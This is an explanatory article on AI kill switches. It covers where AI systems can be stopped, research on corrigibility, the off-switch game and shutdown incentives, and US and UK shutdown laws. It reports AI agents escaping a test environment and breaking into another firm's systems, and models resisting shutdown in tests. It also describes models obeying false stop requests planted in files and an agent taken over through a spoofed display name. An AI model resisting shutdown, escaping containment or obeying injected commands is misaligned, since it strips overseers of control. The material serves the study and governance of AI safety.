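# Kill switches for AI systems: who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and what must hold before restart

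## What is an AI kill switch, and what has to be decided besides building one?

An AI kill switch, or off switch, is any means of stopping an AI system on command. Refineries and chemical plants already have equivalents, automatic safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Calls for something similar in AI grew in July 2026, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as code, accounts and web browsers, with little supervision.) Within days, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order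 a shutdown.

The strongest AI systems have no single off button or plug because they run across many computers, Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The German broadcaster DW, in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), described the switch in the bill as disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. Stopping an AI system therefore means choosing among several actions, which different companies control. It also requires a shutdown power, meaning a legal or contractual right to have the system stopped. A company may be able to switch off a model even if no one has decided when it should, or who else may order it to.

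### What there is to switch off

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference. The company that trained the model, its developer, often keeps the weights to itself, runs the model on servers in data centres and sells access over the internet. A deployer, such as a bank or software firm, builds that access into its own product or work without holding the weights.

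Agents add another part to stop, the program that runs the model. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, illustrates the distinction with email in *The Law of Stop* (2026). A model asked to send an email only emits a request, and a program that holds the account password sends the message. That program is conventional software, so revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection will stop it, whatever the model produces. But the program and the model usually run on servers belonging to different firms. Stopping the program leaves the model answering everyone else, and stopping the model leaves the program carrying out the instructions it already has.

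### From one account to a whole data centre

The bill lists graduated measures, and Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. Together they give roughly this range, from narrowest to broadest.

| Action | Who physically controls it | What carries on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account or a pattern of use | Developer | Service to everyone else |
| Throttle the system (fewer answers per minute, less computing power) | Developer or cloud company | The same activity, more slowly |
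| Disable one capability, or cut an agent off from a tool | Developer for the model, deployer for the tools | Everything else; the agent's program may try another tool |
| Stop inference | Developer, or whoever operates the servers | The agent's program, with instructions already issued |
| Withdraw the model from all users | Developer | Copies of the weights in other hands |
| Withhold the processors | Chip maker or regulator, if the chips had such a lock | Copies running on other chips |
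| Cut the electricity | Utility or data-centre operator | Copies in other buildings |

Companies already sell tools for narrow shutdowns. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Withdrawing a model is blunter because it cuts off careful and reckless customers alike, as happened when Anthropic, another leading developer, pulled two models in June 2026 after a US government order. The bill's list also includes moving whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which doesn't stop anything by itself but makes a shutdown less disruptive.

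Controlling AI through its processors is mostly a proposal. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described chips that would work only with a valid operating licence, so the issuer could disable them by letting the licence lapse. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank thought they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Perez notes that today's export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips and have no effect on chips already running.

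Electricity is different, because in at least one place the authority to cut it is already law. In Texas, the legislature's *S.B. No. 6* of 2025 requires utilities to have a way of curtailing very large customers, connected after the end of that year, when the grid is so short of power that the operator has to cut customers off. Inside Climate News, in *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*, reported that the provision had been nicknamed the "kill switch". The legislature wrote it to manage power shortages, regardless of what a data centre is computing, and it wouldn't reliably stop the computing. In an emergency the grid operator can have a data centre with large backup generators told either to start them or to cut its consumption, and a site that starts its generators can keep its servers running. Where a power cut does work, it stops every customer's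 work in the building, and Perez warns that it may also destroy the logs investigators would need to find out what went wrong.

None of these actions on a developer's own service affects copies of the weights that others hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and OpenAI for some of its models, as developers that publish their weights. It says published weights "cannot be recalled", because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers or cloud accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can monitor such models centrally, and that users can switch off safety tools that sit outside the model. A stolen copy would raise the same difficulty. A government could still stop any one of these copies by going to whoever runs it, but it would have to know that the copy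 existed and where it was.

A shutdown also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Somebody has to deal separately with the messages it has sent, the payments it has made and the records it has changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, lists the assumptions behind the advice to "just switch it off": that people spot the danger in time, that it is confined to components they can reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. These conditions often hold, particularly for a system with clear boundaries and a shutdown procedure that its operators have tested. They are least likely to hold for an agent running uncontrolled on other people's machines.

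The right switch depends on the incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial model, blocking that customer's access or internet address may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, stopping it may require several broad measures at once, which take more coordination and disrupt bystanders more. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say that anyone ordering a shutdown would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

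### A button that nobody pressed

A working switch within everyone's reach can still go unused. Perez gives the example of an escalator's stop button, which anyone may press. The danger is in plain view, and stopping is normally safe. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the stop button, which was marked and within reach. A transit worker shut the escalator off at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

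Bystanders sometimes act. In June the fire department in neighbouring Cambridge described another entrapment in a public notice, *Escalator Safety* (2026). Passers-by had hit the emergency stop, and the trapped person was unhurt. The trade magazine Elevator World (2026) reported that on 31 July the same escalator at Davis station caught a woman's clothing, but a fellow rider pressed the button and she escaped with a hand injury. In between, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders that they could use the buttons. The campaign may well have helped, though a single accident with an alert rider nearby is weak evidence. Training and a clear duty to act don't guarantee a decision either. Pilots whose approach to landing becomes unstable are supposed to break off and go around, but Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that found they do so only about 3% of the time.

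People also press the button for no reason, and a sudden stop can throw escalator riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority was so worried about pranksters that it did not publicise its escalator stop buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London's railway byelaws impose fines for stopping an escalator without cause. A more conspicuous button leads to more rescues but also more pranks. Likewise, making an AI shutdown power easier to use will lead to more mistaken shutdowns.

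### Six questions for a shutdown power

The law can leave most of the decision to stop an escalator to the common sense of whoever is standing there, but a service with millions of users needs clearer rules. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers want AI kill switches while it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A fuller list has six questions.

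- Who may order the shutdown? The developer, the deployer and the company operating the servers can each stop part of an agentic system, and none of them can stop all of it. A government may want the right to make them act.
- On what evidence? The trigger is the event or evidence that must exist before anyone may order a stop. Every passer-by can see a trapped rider. Signs of trouble in a model may be visible only in the developer's own records, and the developer is also the one that loses revenue by stopping.
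- How fast? In one of Perez's scenarios an agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Elsewhere it is haste that does the harm, as in a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the very release that the operators fear.
- Who is told? A hospital that relies on a model needs warning that the model is about to disappear, and other companies may need to know what to look for in their own systems.
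- Who bears the loss? A shutdown costs customers money even when it is right. When it is a mistake, they will want to know who pays. Escalators have produced lawsuits on this very point: in *Holzhauer v. Saks* (1997), a Maryland court would not infer from the accident alone that the escalator's operator was negligent. Where anyone can press the button, it may be impossible to trace a needless stop to anybody.
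- What permits a restart? Someone has to say what the developer must show, and to whom, before the system runs again.

Perez's framework describes four "dimensions" of any legal power to stop a machine, which cover much of this list. Technical affordances are what it is materially possible to stop, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects. They range from suspending an account to cutting the power, and any rule about speed has to work within their limits. Interruption authority is the right to stop something, even over somebody's objection, so it covers who may give the order. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that is enough to justify a stop. Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop, such as whether a passenger's word is enough or only a certified engineer's.

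Standing to contest a shutdown also partly affects who is told about it, since nobody can contest a shutdown they haven't heard about. But some parties need notice even without standing, as the hospital does so that it can prepare.

At Davis station all four dimensions were in good order: there was a button, everyone had permission to press it, the emergency was visible, and recognising it took no expertise. The framework identifies what must be in place for a stop to be possible, but people may still not act. Whether they do depends partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards, which is one reason it matters who bears the losses. Officials and companies will hesitate if they must pay for every false alarm, but they have little reason to be careful if they never pay for a mistake.

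Losses and restart both fall outside the four dimensions. Perez lists liability and "reopening conditions" separately, as further things the law has to fit to the technology, and both need their own rules. A rule for allocating losses has to cover justified shutdowns as well as mistaken ones, because customers lose service either way. Restarting is a new decision, and the person entitled to make it need not be the person who ordered the stop. A credible sign of danger may be enough to halt a system, but showing that the danger has gone takes something more. Without a rule on what evidence is enough, a stop of a few days can last as long as the two sides disagree.

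## What does AI safety research say about off switches, and whom does it put at the switch?

AI safety researchers have written about off switches for nearly two decades, and most of that work concerns a difficulty that escalators do not pose: a capable system might act to keep its own switch from working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing already pictured people controlling thinking machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason why that might be hard. A system can reach almost any goal more reliably if it keeps running, so staying on becomes a useful subgoal, even if nobody programmed the system to value its own survival. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". (In this literature,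 words such as "want" and "prefer" are shorthand for how a system acts.)

Omohundro's argument becomes a prediction only with further assumptions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have many goals at once. If one of them is to respect what people want, avoiding shutdown could hinder its goals overall more than it helps them. Even so, controlled tests have found that some models resist shutdown, most recently in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026).

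### Machines that don't fight the button

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made an early attempt to state the problem formally. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it goes along with whatever its creators consider a correction. Such a system would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would also tend to repair a broken shutdown button, and would keep its programmers in control as the system changed.

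One method they studied was to adjust the system's utility function, the numerical score it gives to outcomes, so that being switched off doesn't lower its score. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this can at best make a system indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a system has no reason to resist its programmers, but also no reason to keep the switch working. No proposal had yet met every requirement, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a post announcing the work.

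A corrigible system accepts correction from its programmers, who control the off switch and decide what counts as a correction. They have this authority because a system with bad goals would refuse the corrections it needed if it could reject those it judged mistaken. The drawback is that a corrigible system obeys a careless programmer as readily as a careful one.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses a narrower problem in systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. Suppose an operator stops a warehouse robot whenever it heads for a busy loading bay. The operator only wants to prevent a collision, but each stop also cuts off rewards the robot would have earned. Over many repetitions, the robot may learn to avoid being stopped, for example by disabling the stop button. It might also learn to seek interruptions if they led to more reward.

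Whether interruptions affect what a robot learns depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, scores an action by the best move that could come next, not the one the robot actually made, so an interruption doesn't lower the score. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, given some limits on how often interruptions occur. Sarsa, a related method, scores an action by the move that actually followed, including any interruption, but a simple modification makes it safely interruptible too.

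Orseau and Armstrong put a human operator at what they call the "big red button". Their proof applies whether or not the operator has a good reason to press it. This is useful to an engineer, who wants the guarantee to hold whoever is on duty, but it also means that the proof can't be used to judge whether the operator should have pressed the button.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the operator's judgement into the model. Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human. It is considering an action but does not know the action's exact value to the human, U. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off.

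Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. A perfectly rational human would permit the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so deferring to that human is worth E[max(U, 0)], with every negative outcome replaced by zero. This average is never lower than E[U] or 0, so deferring is never the worse choice. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

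Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring to a human who judges perfectly is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and the difference of 2 is the value of the human's knowledge.

If the human judges correctly only 80% of the time, for good and bad actions alike, she permits 80% of the good ones, which adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, and 20% of the bad ones, which subtracts 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4. Deferring is now worth 6.8, slightly less than acting at once, so a robot that cares only about her welfare should bypass her. Her mistakes lower the value of deferring by 2.2 points compared with a perfect judge, and 1.8 of those points come from shutdowns that stop actions that would have done good.

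How accurate the human must be depends on how sure the robot already is. The figures below use the same payoffs of +10 and −20.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Best result without deferring | Deferring to a perfect judge | Accuracy above which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (switch itself off) | 5 | 67% |
| 90% | 7 (act) | 9 | 82% |
| 99% | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | 98% |

A robot that is 99% confident should defer only to somebody who is almost never wrong. This holds whether or not the confidence is justified, so an overconfident machine is hard to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

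Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track the real value of the action. The second is the value that would be lost if the overruling were random. The paper's example of someone whose decisions don't track the value, and who therefore shouldn't be given an off switch, is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

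Making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want doesn't solve the problem, because it then can't identify useful actions to propose. The resulting loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

Later work has mostly refined the two players, the robot and the human. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can lead the robot to avoid shutdown even when the human is rational and the robot fully shares the human's interests, and that some obvious remedies make the problem worse. In Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), one condition for guaranteeing safe shutdown is that the system's behaviour keeps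 the human vigilant.

These models include the quality of the person at the switch but not the institution behind that person. In the game, an 80% judge stays at 80%. In practice, the figure would depend on what evidence the developer hands over, how long the judge has to read it, and what happens to the judge after a mistake. An institution could improve or worsen each of these.

A second and perhaps more serious simplification is that the human in the game both makes the decision and enjoys or suffers the result. An official who orders a hospital's model withdrawn is not one of the patients, and a manager who leaves a model running may be thinking of revenue. Either could be perfectly rational and still decide badly for everyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their human could stand for anything from one person to all of humanity, and they leave adding a second human to future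 work. With two humans, someone must settle whose decision counts when they disagree.

### Why useful systems may care about the button

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's goal is what is best for the human. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) drops that assumption because nobody yet knows how to build a system that reliably does what people want. Thornley proves three theorems about agents in general. Each agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it.

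Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. This holds under six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't object to tampering as such.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about whether they are shut down. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can find zero to five facts in a short run, which an early shutdown cuts off, or zero to five in a long run, and within each kind of run it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent can rank any two outcomes and its rankings are consistent. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run, because no two long runs rank equally.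 The agent can therefore be neutral about at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a preference about whether the shutdown happens.

The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. But the same agent will also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button, but an impatient agent is little use for long projects.

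Engineers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that the training had generalised. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still use misleading arguments to persuade its operator not to press it. The choice of operator therefore matters too, since some people are easier to persuade.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop, and compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when told. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares at all about human preferences has a reason to comply. This doesn't refute the theorem, whose conditions may or may not fit real systems, but it makes the judgment of the person making the request more important, because a warning is good evidence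 only if it comes from someone who tends to be right.

The two also differ over the remedy. Thornley has been exploring agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs, and so no stake in whether the button is pressed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents along these lines to collect coins on a grid. The agents worked nearly as designed, but they chose at random between short and long runs even when a long run would yield far more coins. An agent doing valuable work could sacrifice much of that value by choosing this way.

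Another approach is to give the stop command absolute priority over every task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why a large penalty for disobedience isn't enough. If the agent loses 1,000 points for ignoring the command, a task worth 1,001 outweighs the penalty, and any other finite penalty can be outweighed in the same way. In their account, as Perez notes, success also depends on surroundings that can cope with the stop and reach a safe state, which the agent's designer may not control.

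Thornley gives the button to "we humans" and assumes that all humans want the same things. In a footnote, Thornley concedes that this assumption is false and that its falsity raises difficult questions, but sets those questions aside.

### Recognising the person at the switch

An agent that obeys stop commands has to tell genuine ones from false ones. Biyani and colleagues gave their agents a tool for checking whether a request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. In separate runs without the tool, they hid a false stop request in files and data the agents would read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests, while Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped for one. The models most willing to obey genuine requests tended to be the easiest to fool.

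Perez cites a case from outside such tests, in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. That was enough for an agent to follow his orders to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A signature check would probably have prevented this, but it shows only that a message came from whoever holds the operator's key. It doesn't show whether that person was entitled to send it, or whether a regulator could overrule them.

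Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes removing the person from the switch altogether by making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, had already suggested using such a goal as a tripwire. Conitzer adds a design with two nested sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as engineers can make it, and a working off button sits between them.

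A system with modest abilities can't break out of the inner sandbox, so it keeps working. A system with a worrying ability breaks out, presses the button and stops. If the designers are worried about unrestricted internet access, for instance, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down when anyone visits it, and tell the system about the page.

Conitzer offers an informal proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous system this way, provided that four assumptions hold:

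- For every dangerous ability, the designers have provided a way out of the inner sandbox that takes less ability to use.
- Capabilities rise gradually enough that developers test a system able to get out before they build a dangerous one.
- That system does press the button, immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

As Conitzer says, these assumptions are strong, and spelling them out is meant to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. Soares and colleagues raised an older objection, that a system that wants to be shut down has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

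The AI holds the button in this scheme, but people still decide how weak the inner sandbox should be and what happens after the system stops. Conitzer asks who should set up the sandbox, and worries that developers might simply strengthen it and switch the system back on. The paper also describes weaknesses in schemes that leave the button with people, who may misjudge the system or may not want to give up what it earns them. Better information alone won't remove that reluctance, because it comes from their incentives.

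### The international "Off Switch"

MIRI, where the corrigibility work began, has since turned much of its attention to policy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" for the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the US government, the United Nations Security Council or a coalition of states. Barnett and Scher think that AI development on its present course will probably end in catastrophe, and they want a halt. But they argue that even governments that don't share that view should build the capacity, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

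Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, and those about the Off Switch cover much of what the mathematical papers leave out. They ask which bodies are best placed to control the switch, what the chain of command would be for shutting down AI training or a system in use, and whether the world needs a new institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also ask whether a US president could legally halt AI development tomorrow.

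They ask which capabilities and behaviours should lead to a halt, and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. They expect the switch to have several levels, each with its own threshold. They add that the decision has to anticipate danger, because pressing the switch too late would be useless. They also ask how to keep the switch from people who would use it to seize power, and from a misaligned AI that would use it against other AI systems.

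Barnett and Scher offer questions, with a few references to earlier work, and say themselves that plans for an Off Switch lack a concrete goal. They are also designing for an unusual case, a worldwide halt lasting decades, which needs treaties and inspections of computing hardware. An order against one commercial model may instead need a named official, a telephone number and a deadline. Their question about chains of command applies fairly well to both cases. Their list of Off Switch questions leaves out others, such as who should pay for false alarms, which they note could be costly.

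The charge that safety research ignores the decision to stop is therefore only partly fair. It applies to the work on indifference and interruptibility, which assumes that a programmer or operator controls the off switch but doesn't examine that person's role. It applies less to the off-switch game, where the human's judgement determines whether the robot should defer at all. Thornley and Conitzer both say which questions about people they are leaving to others. That is reasonable for mathematicians, but policymakers who adopt the idea of an off switch can easily lose the caveats. Barnett and Scher's agenda has listed authority, triggers and seizure as topics for the field since at least 2025.

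The field has produced few answers. Perez, whose project reviewed roughly 130 sources, finds real but incomplete progress on engineering shutdown mechanisms and less progress on the law. The law is the more pressing problem for most of today's commercial models, because their developers can already stop the servers that run them.

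## What do current laws and proposals say about shutting an AI system down?

No American law written for AI lets a federal official order the shutdown of a running model. The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power, and Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system already in operation. South Korea and Vietnam have gone further, at least in law, with emergency powers already in force. The European Union's AI Act calls for a stop button but gives no public authority the right to use it. In Britain, members of both Houses of Parliament have proposed a last-resort shutdown power for ministers, but the government has rejected it.

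Most of these laws and proposals specify who may order a shutdown, but few have rules on who pays for it or how it ends.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. It has one cosponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran, and has not become law. In early October, Perez wrote that it was with the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Perez's account of the introduced version matches that draft on the main powers, the appeal route and the lack of a time limit or restart conditions.

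The bill applies only to companies that meet three conditions. A company must operate an AI system, or a product built on one, that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop at ordinary cloud prices. It must offer that system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A deployer can qualify if it earns enough from a product built on somebody else's model. The bill would not cover a young company with a very capable model and little revenue, and it probably would not cover a developer that publishes its weights and sells no hosted access. The bill directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to revise both definitions within 90 days and every year after that, which could change who is covered.

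Also within 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to keep the means to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated scheme that starts with throttling, but wouldn't have to adopt it. The bill leaves the practical side of shutting a system down to voluntary standards from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These are due within 180 days, so companies could face the requirement three months before they see the guidance.

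The power to order a shutdown belongs to the Secretary, who must act through CISA's director and consult both the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
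- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without authorisation.

Events inside structured testing don't count, so it is arguable whether the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test, would have qualified. An emergency order would also require that the incident had already happened, whereas the graduated scheme would apply once there was evidence of a "credible risk" of one.

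The Secretary can then order any action proportionate to the incident, including the four listed above. As soon as practicable, the company has to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a running system generates), tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must check compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary must also report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report or for the shutdown itself, and users have no right to advance warning. The company has 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, which is a long time if the Secretary has no other way of finding out.

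A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and must comply in the meantime. If the Secretary hasn't answered within five days, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Customers can't petition the Secretary or ask the court for review.

Fines run up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company at the bill's revenue floor earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the maximum daily fine would equal about two weeks of that revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of a day's revenue. Companies aren't fined for small or technical violations that they correct within 30 days.

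Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies hand over. Users would learn that an order exists and Congress would learn the reasons for it, but the evidence behind it might never become public.

The bill has no provisions on when an order expires, what would justify lifting it, or compensation. Preserving the weights keeps a restart possible, but an order would stand until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. A careful Secretary could write an end date into an individual order, since the action has to be proportionate, but the bill doesn't require one.

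One supporter of the bill, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, calls it a braking system that lets American AI accelerate, and argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets.

### Other American bills and laws

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By early December, it was one of three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress has passed none of them.

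The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Nobody depends on the model at that point, so the questions about notice and customers' losses hardly arise. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability covers harm done by a model, so it wouldn't determine who pays when the government takes away a model that a hospital uses.

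California's legislature passed S.B. 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability. Developers would have had to write down in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down, taking into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The decision would have stayed with the developer, and no public official could have ordered a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act has no similar requirement to set the conditions in advance.

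The laws that states have enacted are mostly about reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get round its controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law gives the recipient of a report any power to interrupt the model.

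Only one American law in Perez's survey, California's AI Transparency Act, contains a binding duty to stop anything. If a company licenses out its image, video or audio generator and learns that a licensee has disabled the feature that marks output as AI-made, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, which stays available to everyone else.

A failed California bill, the PAUSE Act, went into more detail about restarting, though only for a single conversation. It covered companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. If a user credibly expressed being in crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator, who was an employee or agent of the chatbot's operator, had read the message in context and decided what to do.

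### Britain's last-resort powers

The British proposal covers more of the six questions than the American one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it as a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's cyber-security rules for essential services. Eleven other MPs signed it, seven of them Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Headlines such as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* used the term "kill switch", but the clause, published as UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), does not.

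The proposal would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This test would have allowed a shutdown before any catastrophe occurred, but only once there were reasonable grounds to believe a network had been compromised. It would have covered AI systems that people were misusing as well as those acting by themselves.

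Data-centre operators would have had to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure channel to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. None of the American proposals includes drills. Within seven days of a direction, the Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause does not require anyone to notify the people and businesses using the system.

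The regulations would have had to include "post-mortem processes" that an operator must complete before its data centre could resume work, including an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence. The other shutdown powers described here contain less about restarting. However, the clause does not specify who decides whether the measures are good enough, and its restart conditions cover only data centres. If the Secretary of State had stopped one AI system and left the data centre running, the clause would have set no condition for restarting that system.

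The compensation rule oddly covers enforcement action but not the original direction. Breaching the rules on preparation and restart would have been an offence, and officials who suspected one could have closed premises or turned systems off themselves. The operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel or vary the requirements or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the direction at once had no stated way to seek compensation, although it could presumably still have sought judicial review.

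When the Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026, Sobel argued that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs did not vote on his clause. They voted down three other amendments, then passed the bill at third reading without a division (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

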